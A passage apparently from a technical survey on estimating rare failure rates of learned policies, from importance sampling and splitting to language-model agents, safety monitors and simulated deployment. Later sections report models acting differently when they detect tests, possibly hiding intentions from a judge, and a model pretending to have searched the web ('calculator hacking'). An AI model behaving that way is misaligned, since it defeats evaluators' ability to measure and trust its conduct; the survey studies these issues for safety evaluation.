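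Simulation can miss rare executions that contribute heavily to the expected number of failures. In an earlier example, a policy behaves perfectly in 999 of every thousand executions and fails 999 times in the remaining one. A sample of 100 executions has a 90% chance of containing no failures, and such a sample would suggest an expected count of zero. A sound interval has to allow for the largest total that a single execution could produce. Budde and colleagues investigate how to find an upper limit on this total and recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error across the whole distribution of outcomes.

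### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers failure rates such as one per billion hours, a common target for critical aircraft systems. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, showing such a rate with 95% confidence takes three times that long without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running in parallel.

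Redundancy is meant to avoid the need to test for very rare failures directly. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 uses, a rate that a test can measure, would fail together only once in 100 million uses if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can simply assume independence for design faults. Confirming independence at this level would require measuring how often the two programs fail together, which is the test that redundancy was meant to avoid. Two networks trained on the same data have the same problem.

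Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics. Suppose a tester starts with no preference among possible failure rates and then sees t hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another s hours is then

t / (t + s)

When s = t, this probability is one half. After a million failure-free hours, the next million are as likely as not to contain a failure, and it would take 99 million failure-free hours to raise the chance of a failure-free next million to 99%. A stronger claim needs strong evidence from outside the test, and a proof about the policy can supply some of it, at least for the modelled environment.

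Both arguments are about counting failures, so they apply to neural networks as much as to ordinary programs. Retraining changes the network, so testing has to start again from zero. A fast simulator makes each run much quicker, but showing that the failure rate is below a limit ten times lower still takes ten times as many runs.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that has become popular for learned systems, also needs many runs when failures are rare. It gives each run a score, such as one that rises as a robot gets closer to an obstacle. From the scores of K calibration runs, it computes a bound C that the next run's score will not exceed with probability at least 1 − δ. The method assumes only that all the runs are drawn independently from the same distribution.

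C is the p-th smallest calibration score, where p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. If p is larger than K, no such score exists and the bound is infinite. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, derive the minimum number of runs from this:

K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ = 1/δ − 1

For δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 999,999 runs, and C is the worst score among them. If that score is safe, the next run is safe with probability at least 0.999999.

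This is a third of what the rule of three requires, because the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. With a single set of 999,999 runs, there is a 37% chance that future runs exceed C more often than once in a million. Lindemann and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the tester can be, say, 95% confident that the particular C is good enough. For δ = 10⁻⁶, a simple formula based on Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.5 trillion runs, and one better suited to small δ requires about 16 million. The exact calculation gives three million, the same as the rule of three.

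### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. The tester draws executions from a changed distribution Q instead of the true distribution P and gives each execution ω a weight:

w(ω) = P(ω) / Q(ω)

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the bad executions, divided by the number of runs. It is right on average because each bad execution ω occurs in a run with probability Q(ω) and has weight P(ω)/Q(ω), so its expected contribution is P(ω).

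In the three-state chain, an execution from "normal" reaches "bad" in two steps with probability one in a million. Suppose the tester raises the probability of moving from "strained" to "bad" from 0.001 to 0.5. Each such step gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each step from "strained" back to "normal" gets a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. A run fails with probability 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, and each failing run counts as 0.002 of a failure, so the average is still 10⁻⁶. But reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes about 200,000 runs instead of 100 million.

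Raising the probability of moving from "normal" to "strained" to 0.5 as well makes a quarter of all runs fail, each with a weight of 0.000004. About 300 runs are then enough. In theory, if Q produced only bad executions, in the right proportions, each would have the same weight p, and a single run would give the exact answer. O'Kelly and colleagues note that constructing this Q requires already knowing p.

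The method works well with policies that choose actions at random. If the 0.001 in "strained" comes from a policy that picks a ruinous action one time in a thousand, the tester can make the simulated policy pick it half the time. The tester can read the true probability needed for the weight from the network's output.

Importance sampling has three requirements. The tester must be able to compute the ratio P/Q for every random choice, which is impossible if the simulator does not expose its random numbers. Every bad execution that can occur under P must also be possible under Q. The weights of the bad executions must not vary too much, or a few runs will determine the result. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) warn in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* that a badly chosen distribution can make the variance higher than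 that of plain sampling.

### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the probabilities alone and breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers*, explain it with one of its first applications, neutrons passing through a shield. Very few neutrons get through, but many of those that reach one depth go on to reach the next. If γᵢ is the probability of reaching level i from level i − 1, the probability of getting through all m levels is

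γ = γ₁ · γ₂ · … · γₘ

For a warehouse robot, the levels could be distances from the nearest person, such as 3 metres, 2 metres, 1.2 metres, 70 centimetres, 30 centimetres and contact. Suppose each level has a probability of 0.1, so that a collision has a probability of one in a million. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Start 1,000 runs, and stop each one when the robot comes within 3 metres of a person or the trip ends.
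2. Save the complete state of the simulation for the 100 or so runs that reach 3 metres.
3. Start 1,000 new runs from these saved states, chosen at random, and stop them at 2 metres.
4. Do the same for the remaining levels, and multiply the six fractions.

The relative variance of one fraction is (1 − γᵢ)/(n · γᵢ), or 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. For a product of independent estimates, the relative variances approximately add. Six levels therefore give 0.054, whose square root is a relative standard error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million complete runs for the same precision, compared with 6,000 partial runs here. For an estimate of 10⁻⁶, Jegourel and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. These figures are a best case, because many of the later runs descend from the same few early ones. The estimates for different levels are therefore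 not fully independent, and the true error can be larger.

The accuracy of splitting depends heavily on the choice of levels. With two levels, each reached with probability 0.001, and 3,000 runs per level, the total number of runs is the same, but the relative error rises from 23% to 82%. The three-state chain allows only two levels, because it has only one state between "normal" and "bad". With 1,000 runs per level, there is about a 60% chance that no run gets through both levels and the estimate is zero. Splitting suits failures that build up gradually, so importance sampling is a better choice for this chain.

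Splitting doesn't require the tester to know any probabilities, but the simulator must be able to save and restore its complete state, including any memory the policy has. Some randomness must also remain after each level, because if the policy and the environment are deterministic once a run has started, every copy of a saved state ends the same way.

The last requirement is a score that measures how close an execution is to failure. Ideally, a higher score always means a higher probability of failing. Jegourel and colleagues say that such a score is hard to construct automatically, though two of the tools below now derive one from the model and the property. A bad score wastes most of the simulation effort. For example, if collisions mostly happen because a robot suddenly accelerates from 5 metres away, a score based on distance causes the method to copy slow, close approaches that are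 quite safe.

### Ten queries with known answers

A comparison of verification tools called QComp 2023 tested both methods on queries with known or approximately known answers. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran five tools on ten queries about queues, chemical reactions and fault trees, with probabilities between 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. None of the models contained a learned policy. Each tool had 1, 5, 10 and 30 minutes. These are some of the 30-minute results, with 95% intervals:

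| Query | True value | DFTRES (importance sampling) | FIG (splitting) | MODES (splitting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue reaches six before it empties | 9.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ ± 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ ± 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ± 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Queue reaches six within 565 time units | 9.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ ± 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ ± 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ ± 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Computer system fails within one time unit | 2.20 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ ± 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ ± 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ ± 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
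| Aircraft electronics fail within one time unit | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ ± 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ ± 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ ± 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

DFTRES estimated a probability of less than one in a billion within one minute, with an error far below 1%. FIG and MODES had to use plain sampling on the two fault trees in the last two rows, because a few quick component failures cause most breakdowns, which leaves no intermediate stages at which to split a simulation run.

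The exception is the second row, where DFTRES returned 9.4 × 10⁻⁹ ± 3 × 10⁻⁹ after one minute for a probability of 9.00 × 10⁻⁸. The estimate is about a tenth of the true value, and the whole interval lies far below it. Running the tool for half an hour hardly improved the result. DFTRES was extremely accurate on the first query about the same model, so accuracy on one property did not guarantee accuracy on another.

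The published figures may also make the tools look more accurate than they are in practice. Each tool could run with default settings or with custom commands, and when the two results differed by 15% or more, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported the one closer to the true value. Someone with a new policy couldn't choose between results this way because they wouldn't know the true value.

A fifth tool, RAGTIMER, computes a sound lower bound from part of the state space. For one chemical reaction with a true probability of 3.06 × 10⁻⁷, its bound was 3.0 × 10⁻⁷. For another, with a true probability of 1.70 × 10⁻⁷, its bound was 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is correct but too low to be useful.

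### How an estimate can be confidently wrong

The standard error of a weighted estimate is computed from the same runs as the estimate. If those runs miss an important group of failures, the standard error also leaves out the variance those failures would add.

Suppose the three-state chain has a second route to failure. From "normal" it moves to a new state, "confused", with probability 0.003, and from there to "bad" with probability 0.003. The probability of failing in two steps is then 10⁻⁵, nine tenths of it through "confused". A tester who doesn't know about this route raises the two probabilities on the "strained" route to 0.5 and leaves those on the new route unchanged. In 1,000 runs, about 250 fail, almost certainly all through "strained". The tester's estimate is 10⁻⁶, with an estimated relative error of 5%, but the true value is ten times higher. About one batch in a hundred contains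 a failure through "confused". That failure has a weight of 1, which raises the estimate to 0.001, a hundred times too high. The estimates average to the true value over many batches, but a tester usually runs only one.

Long horizons cause a different problem. Suppose the tester wants to estimate the original three-state chain's probability of failing within a million steps, which is 0.63, and changes only the step from "strained" to "bad", so that half of all visits to "strained" end in "bad". Among 10,000 runs of the changed chain, the longest typically fails after about 14 visits, or 14,000 steps. Most failures in the original chain happen much later, so the sample contains no runs like them. Such runs would have enormous weights, since every harmless visit to "strained" nearly doubles the weight. A typical batch gives an estimate of around 0.015 with a standard error of about 0.002.

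The tester can detect the second error by averaging the weights of all runs, good and bad. The average should be about 1, because the probabilities of all executions add up to 1, but here it is about 0.015. The tester can also check how much of the total comes from the few largest weights. In this example, a single run out of 10,000 can easily supply a tenth of it.

Neither check helps with the "confused" state, where the weights average 1 and the bad runs all have the same weight. A different method or a different changed distribution does help. A batch of 300,000 plain runs would have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure, compared with only 26% if the estimate of 10⁻⁶ were correct. The tester could also see which route the failing run took. In QComp, the FIG and DFTRES intervals for the problematic query did not overlap even after one minute, so anyone using both tools would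 have known that something was wrong.

The change in the interval's width over time is another clue. With six times as many runs, an interval should shrink by a factor of about 2.4. Between 5 and 30 minutes, the DFTRES interval for the problematic query instead widened from ± 1 × 10⁻⁹ to ± 5 × 10⁻⁹. Intervals often widen when rare runs with large weights begin to turn up. The query allows the queue to empty and fill again many times, so the cause may be the same as in the long-horizon example, but Andriushchenko and colleagues don't explain the widening.

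Finally, the tester can try the same settings on a smaller version of the model that an exact model checker can solve. If the estimate disagrees with the exact result, the tester can rule the settings out, but agreement doesn't prove that they will work on the full model.

### Finding failures and measuring their rate

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applies statistical model checking to neural policies. The networks steer a car in Racetrack, a grid game in which the car must reach the finish without hitting a wall and an acceleration sometimes has no effect. The tool simulates the induced Markov chain from each starting cell. A map of the results can show where a network tends to crash. Such a map needs a precision of only one percentage point, which takes about 20,000 plain runs per cell. A failure that occurs once in a million runs would almost certainly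 not appear in a sample of that size.

Uesato and colleagues studied a humanoid agent that fell once in 110,000 episodes. They used a second network to predict how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting condition. The final agent fails too rarely to train the predictor, so they trained it on earlier versions of the agent, which failed much more often. To find a failure, their program draws many starting conditions, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

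| Agent | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |

These are the median numbers of episodes before the first failure, over five agents of each kind. The median speed-up was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. A simpler search, which replayed the starting conditions of failures from training, needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the humanoid.

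The 33 episodes can't be used to estimate how often the humanoid falls in normal use, because the program chose the most dangerous starts. To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling with the same predictor. If f(x) is the probability of failing from start x, they prove that the best method picks each start in proportion to its normal probability times √f(x). Suppose 99% of starts are easy, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and 1% are hard, with 10⁻⁴. The overall failure rate is then about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the best method picks hard starts about 9% of the time, whereas a search for the most dangerous starts would pick only hard ones.

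A search for failures should use only hard starts. It then finds one after about 10,000 runs on average, 50 times faster than random testing. The best estimator of the failure rate still spends 91% of its runs on easy starts, because half of all failures begin there, and it needs only about 40% fewer runs than plain sampling. A method that finds failures much faster therefore doesn't necessarily measure their rate much faster. It does so only when most failures come from a small set of starts that the predictor can recognise. This seems to have been true of the humanoid, since Uesato and colleagues report that their method reduced the computation needed for a reliable estimate from more than training required to a practical level.

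The estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as the predictor never assigns zero risk to a start from which the agent can fail. Inaccuracy makes the estimate less efficient, though, and a very low predicted risk can hide failures as the "confused" state did. The approach assumes that early versions of an agent fail in similar ways to the final one. If training removes the old faults and introduces a new one, the predictor will probably direct tests to the wrong starts.

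#### Driving and robots

O'Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a driving policy based on deep learning gets into dangerous situations on a simulated highway. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run. The other cars imitated human drivers, with behaviour learned from recordings of real highway traffic. To find a good changed distribution, they used the cross-entropy method:

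1. Simulate a batch of traffic situations.
2. Select the most dangerous ones, usually between 1% and 20% of the batch.
3. Shift the distribution of traffic towards these situations, and simulate a new batch.
4. After several rounds, draw a final sample from the best distribution and weight the results.

This made the evaluation 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling. With that speedup, estimating a one-in-a-million probability would take 5 to 50 million runs instead of 100 million, which is still a lot for a photorealistic simulator. The search also ranks dangerous situations by how likely they are in ordinary traffic, which engineers can use to decide what to fix first.

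Scher and colleagues developed a method for computing the probability that a robot violates a temporal-logic specification. The method treats all the random disturbances in a run as one long list of numbers. It starts from known lists that cause a violation and changes them randomly to generate new ones, and it computes the failure probability from this process. The robot can be a black box with unobserved internal states, but the distribution of the disturbances must be known and must not depend on the robot's state. For example, wheel slip that gets worse at high speed would have to be part of the robot's model instead of the disturbance.

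Much recent work on robots looks for violations without measuring their rate. *ROVER*, by Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), checks black-box policies against temporal rules such as speed limits and smooth turning, and uses the results to guide retraining. The researchers evaluated 100 runs of a policy in a racing game. They recommend a closer look at edge cases when the worst violation is far more severe than the average one, but this warning sign is useful only if the sample includes a severe failure. A one-in-a-million failure has a 0.01% chance of appearing in 100 runs, and even 100 runs without a failure would only support an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. Sakano and colleagues state that they do not address rare-event simulation.

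In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) combine model checking with a search for violations. They group the states in recorded executions into a small graph and check it with Storm. If Storm finds no violation, the policy may still fail in executions that were not recorded, so they run it from the states with the highest estimated risk and push it towards situations that the recordings barely cover. In their experiments, the combined method found more, and more varied, violations than earlier search methods.

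The number of violations from such a search can't be turned into a failure rate. The search starts from risky states and alters them along the way, without tracking how likely the altered states are in normal operation. The algorithm also records a violation when a learned risk estimate exceeds a threshold, whether or not the policy fails. The violations are still useful for retraining, and they can show a tester which probabilities to raise in importance sampling.

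## Checking language-model agents

A language model can serve as an agent's policy. It reads and writes text, and some of what it writes takes effect as actions, such as running a command or sending an email. It writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system usually draws the next token at random from this distribution.

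A language-model agent's state is its whole context, which consists of the instructions, the conversation, tool results and everything the model has written. If ω is the current text and σ is a token, the text becomes ωσ with probability f(σ | ω), where f is the network's output. Text generation is therefore a Markov chain. The chain has no cycles, because every step makes the text longer, and a length limit makes it finite. In principle, a model checker could compute the probability of a harmful response by working backwards from the harmful texts.

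In practice there are far too many states to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a prompt has about 3 × 10²² continuations of five tokens. The model checker can't leave any out, because a softmax policy gives every continuation a nonzero probability.

An agent also interacts with an environment. When it searches the web, runs a program or asks the user a question, the next part of its context comes from outside the network, and nobody has a formal model that assigns a probability to each possible search result or reply. Most existing work covers only a single response, before the environment matters. The rest replaces the environment with a learned model, such as a Markov chain fitted to logs or a second language model that imitates the tools.

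### Cutting the token tree

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, make the chain small enough to check by keeping only the likeliest continuations. Their tool, LLMChecker, works as follows:

1. Start from a fixed prompt, such as "The player won because".
2. Take the most likely next tokens in order until their probabilities add up to at least α, but never take more than k tokens.
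3. Send the remaining probability to a terminal state that stands for all other continuations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new text until it is L tokens longer than the prompt.
5. Give every text a numerical score, for instance for gendered words, sentiment or similarity to a protected work.
6. Use Storm to check a PCTL query about the scores.

Checking language-model agents relies on the models concentrating their probability on a few tokens. In a test with 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens of the Gemma models had a combined probability of more than 90% on average. Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same combined probability.

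Given the prompt "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and five new tokens, Mistral-7B had a probability of 0.0365 of producing text that leaned male and 0.0030 of producing text that leaned female. The chain for the male query had 255,085 states. Encoding it took over six hours, and building and checking the model took another seven. Given the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a probability of 0.33 of continuing with text that scored above 90 for similarity to the original, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B.

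These probabilities are exact for the cut tree but only lower bounds for the language model itself, because the terminal state counts as text without the event. If the retained tokens have a combined probability of exactly 0.8 at every step, the tree retains 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability after five steps, and the other 67% lies outside it. The true probability of male-leaning text could then be anywhere from 0.0365 to about 0.71. The share outside is smaller when the last token selected brings the total well above 0.8, and larger when the cap of k tokens stops the selection before it reaches 0.8. One test generated ten tokens with α = 0.6, and the same calculation puts more than 99% of the probability outside the tree.

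Rare outputs are the most likely to be missing from the tree. A token with probability 0.001 is seldom kept, so a harmful response that begins with it has probability zero in the tree. When Gross and colleagues raised the cap for Gemma-2B from 9 tokens to 32,000, with α = 0.9 and only two new tokens, the probability of male-leaning text rose from 0.004 to 0.005 and the number of states rose from 499 to 9,637. Omitting at most one millionth of the probability over five tokens would require keeping about 99.99998% of it at every step. Long texts are a problem even when few tokens are kept, because three tokens per step give 5 × 10⁴⁷ texts after 100 steps.

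A second query on the same tree could compute the probability of ending up outside the cut, which would turn each result into a sound interval, but the published results don't include this probability. The cut would be exact for a deployed system that discards unlikely tokens by the same rule and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Gross and colleagues considered rescaling but kept the original probabilities to stay close to the language model.

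### A Markov chain learned from logs

For an agent that acts over many steps, Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, learn a small Markov chain from recorded executions. An expert chooses a list of yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is one abstract state, so n facts give at most 2ⁿ states. A program translates the recordings into these states and counts the transitions. The estimated probability of moving from s to s′ is

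P̂(s, s′) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + v(s))

where n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from s to s′, n(s) is the number of all recorded moves from s, and v(s) is the number of next states that the expert considers possible. Adding 1 to each count, known as Laplace smoothing, prevents a possible move from getting probability zero just because the recordings don't contain it.

While the agent runs, PRISM computes the probability that it will stay safe, given its current abstract state. If this probability falls below a threshold, say 0.9, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt or halts the agent. In simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. A strict version that halts the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

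ProbGuard's statistical guarantee is "probably approximately correct". Given enough recordings, with confidence 1 − δ, the learned chain's probability of staying safe differs by at most ε from that of an unknown true Markov chain over the same abstract states. The guarantee therefore assumes that those states contain everything relevant to what happens next. With only the two facts above, an agent that left the kitchen a minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, although the second is much closer to breaking a ten-minute rule. Wang and Wei solve this timing problem in their driving tests by adding a countdown to the state. But a language model can react to any detail of its context, and no short list of facts records every detail.

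The error ε is absolute, so with ε = 0.01, a learned chain that gives a failure probability of zero is compatible with a true probability of 1%. Smoothing also distorts small probabilities. If a state has four possible next states and 184 recorded moves, none of them to the unsafe state, the formula still gives the unsafe state a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%. That may suit a cautious monitor, but it can't be used to tell whether the true probability is one in a thousand or one in a million.

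The number of recordings needed grows with the square of a "conditioning number", which measures how much small errors in the transitions can add up to in the final probability. In the driving tests this number was between 10⁷ and 10⁸. At 10⁷, with ten states and ε = δ = 0.05, a state with two equally likely successors must be visited about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ times. Wang and Wei therefore dropped the smoothing for driving and accepted a narrower guarantee that covers only the monitored safety property. They also learned each driving model from just 30 executions, which they acknowledge is well below what certification requires. The monitor still gave a warning before every violation, up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. The driving system combined neural networks with handwritten rules and was not a language model.

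Warnings may also change the agent's behavior once they appear in its prompt. The recordings were made before deployment, and ProbGuard doesn't update the chain afterwards, so the guarantee doesn't cover the changed behavior.

### One prompt or many

Research on rare outputs deals with two different probabilities. For a fixed prompt c, the only randomness is in the response x. Writing h(x, c) = 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, the probability of harm is

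p(c) = Σ_x π(x | c) · h(x, c)

For prompts drawn from a distribution D, it is the average

p_D = Σ_c D(c) · p(c)

Suppose one model responds harmfully to every prompt with probability 10⁻⁶, and a second always responds harmfully to one prompt in a million and never to the rest. Both have p_D = 10⁻⁶. Someone who sends the same prompt 10,000 times has a 1% chance of getting at least one harmful response from the first model, but gets either 10,000 harmful responses or none from the second. A filter that recognises the dangerous prompts would make the second model safe, but no prompt filter would help with the first.

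#### Errors of the automatic judge

Both probabilities depend on how the tester recognises harm. A simple program can look for a particular word, but deciding whether a response is harmful usually takes a judge, which is another language model that labels responses. If the judge misses a share m of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the measured rate is

p · (1 − m) + (1 − p) · f

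If the true failure rate is p = 10⁻⁶ and the judge misses a fraction m = 0.3 of failures, the estimate falls to 7 × 10⁻⁷, which hardly matters. But if the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, the measured rate is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the true rate. Drawing more samples doesn't reduce this error. People can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged response, if there are few enough, but this doesn't find the failures the judge missed.

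### From single tokens to whole responses

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) avoid the need for a judge by estimating how often a prompt from an artificial distribution makes a model produce one particular token. The model always picks its most likely token, so all the randomness is in the prompt. They compared five methods on eight kinds of prompt, including English, Spanish and text in capitals. In two sets of results, a constant guess had average errors of 6.5 and 6.9 on their scale, while two forms of importance sampling had errors between 2.2 and 3.3. Neither form was better on every kind of prompt. The results are statistical estimates for a single token, so they don't cover harm that depends on a whole response.

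In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate p(c), the risk that a whole response to one fixed prompt is harmful. They use importance sampling, drawing responses from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful ones more often. To alter the copy, they subtract the network's average internal activations on safe examples from its average on unsafe ones, then add the difference to its activations as it writes. They keep the importance weights from varying too much by blending the two models or switching back to the original after the first few tokens.

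One study tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A test with one response per request would have missed nearly all of this risk. Estimates from importance sampling mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

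The agreement supports the method only for probabilities large enough to measure with 10,000 samples. One of the estimates for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to confirm by plain sampling in practice. An estimate can be far too low without any sign of it if the altered model favours one kind of harmful response and the original model produces another, as in the earlier example of the "confused" state. The comparison also doesn't test the judge, because both sets of estimates use the same judge. Angell and colleagues list the judge's mistakes as a source of error and note that a capable misaligned model could produce harm that the judge doesn't detect.

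The probability of a harmful response depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Another model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewrite. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will respond harmfully when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

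The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments cover only single responses from models that don't reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues give a formula for longer conversations, which simulates the user and multiplies the importance weights of all the model's turns, but they haven't tested it. Over many turns this product could vary enormously, which is the usual problem with importance sampling over long horizons.

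### Forecasting from thousands of prompts to many more

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the risks of individual prompts to predict what will happen with far more prompts than anyone has tested. Let Q(n) be the level of risk that one prompt in n exceeds. With 1,000 test prompts, one can read off Q(100) and roughly Q(1,000), but not Q(100,000). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

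−log(−log Q(n)) = c + d · log n

for some constants c and d. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest one in 100 prompts has a risk of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest one in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves from 8 to 4 as the number of prompts grows tenfold. According to the formula, it halves again with each further tenfold increase, so the risk is 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. We can therefore predict, from a test in which no response was harmful, that a larger deployment will include a prompt that fails one time in ten. The prediction is sensitive to the data. If the measured risk at 1,000 had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 would be about 0.01 instead of 0.1.

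In the main experiments, the prompts asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. With 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts of the probability of at least one harmful response in up to 500,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

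These forecasts are extrapolations without confidence intervals. The experiments cover deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries too, but nobody has checked this. They also assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if users find new uses for a model or attackers adapt to it.

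Most of the experiments replace the judge with the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. This probability comes directly from the network's output, so there are no false alarms, but it leaves out every other way of conveying the same information. A smaller test used responses sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, although a keyword can also appear in a useless response. Another experiment measured how likely a model was to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. All of these tests cover single responses.

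### Replaying real conversations

The distribution that matters most for a deployed model is the one its users produce. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) sample it directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next response. Language models then label the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share flagged is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

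After each release, they measured the same rates in real use. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, though they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

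The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real system, and estimate that without them the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Using more conversations would have reduced the statistical error but not the error caused by these differences.

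The rates are ordinary statistical estimates for the sampled conversations, and one can calculate a confidence interval for them. Using them to forecast the next model's behavior is extrapolation, because people may use that model differently. The judge adds an error that comparing the forecast with the rate after release can't reveal, because the same judge labels both sets of responses. If it misses a third of the cases both times, the forecast can match the measured rate even though the true rate is 50% higher. Some categories also require the judge to read the model's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

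Real conversations have an advantage over invented tests because they contain fewer clues that the agent is being tested. The state includes the whole context, and therefore any such clues, so a policy can behave well in exactly the states that contain them. When GPT-5.2 guessed whether records came from tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. The rate for simulated deployment was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

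The method uses plain sampling, so it can easily miss rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but leave this to future work.

#### Imitating the tools

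Most of the study covers only a model's next response, but agents that write software make hundreds of tool calls. Running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 recorded runs of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by the company's own staff. This second model had access to the original recording, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of earlier tool results and read-only versions of network services.

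Another model then tried to tell real executions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of cases when the imitator had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that typical simulated executions look realistic, but unusual tool results, such as a corrupted file or a half-finished download, may still occur at a different rate than in reality, and many rare failures may depend on them.

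### A distribution built for the test

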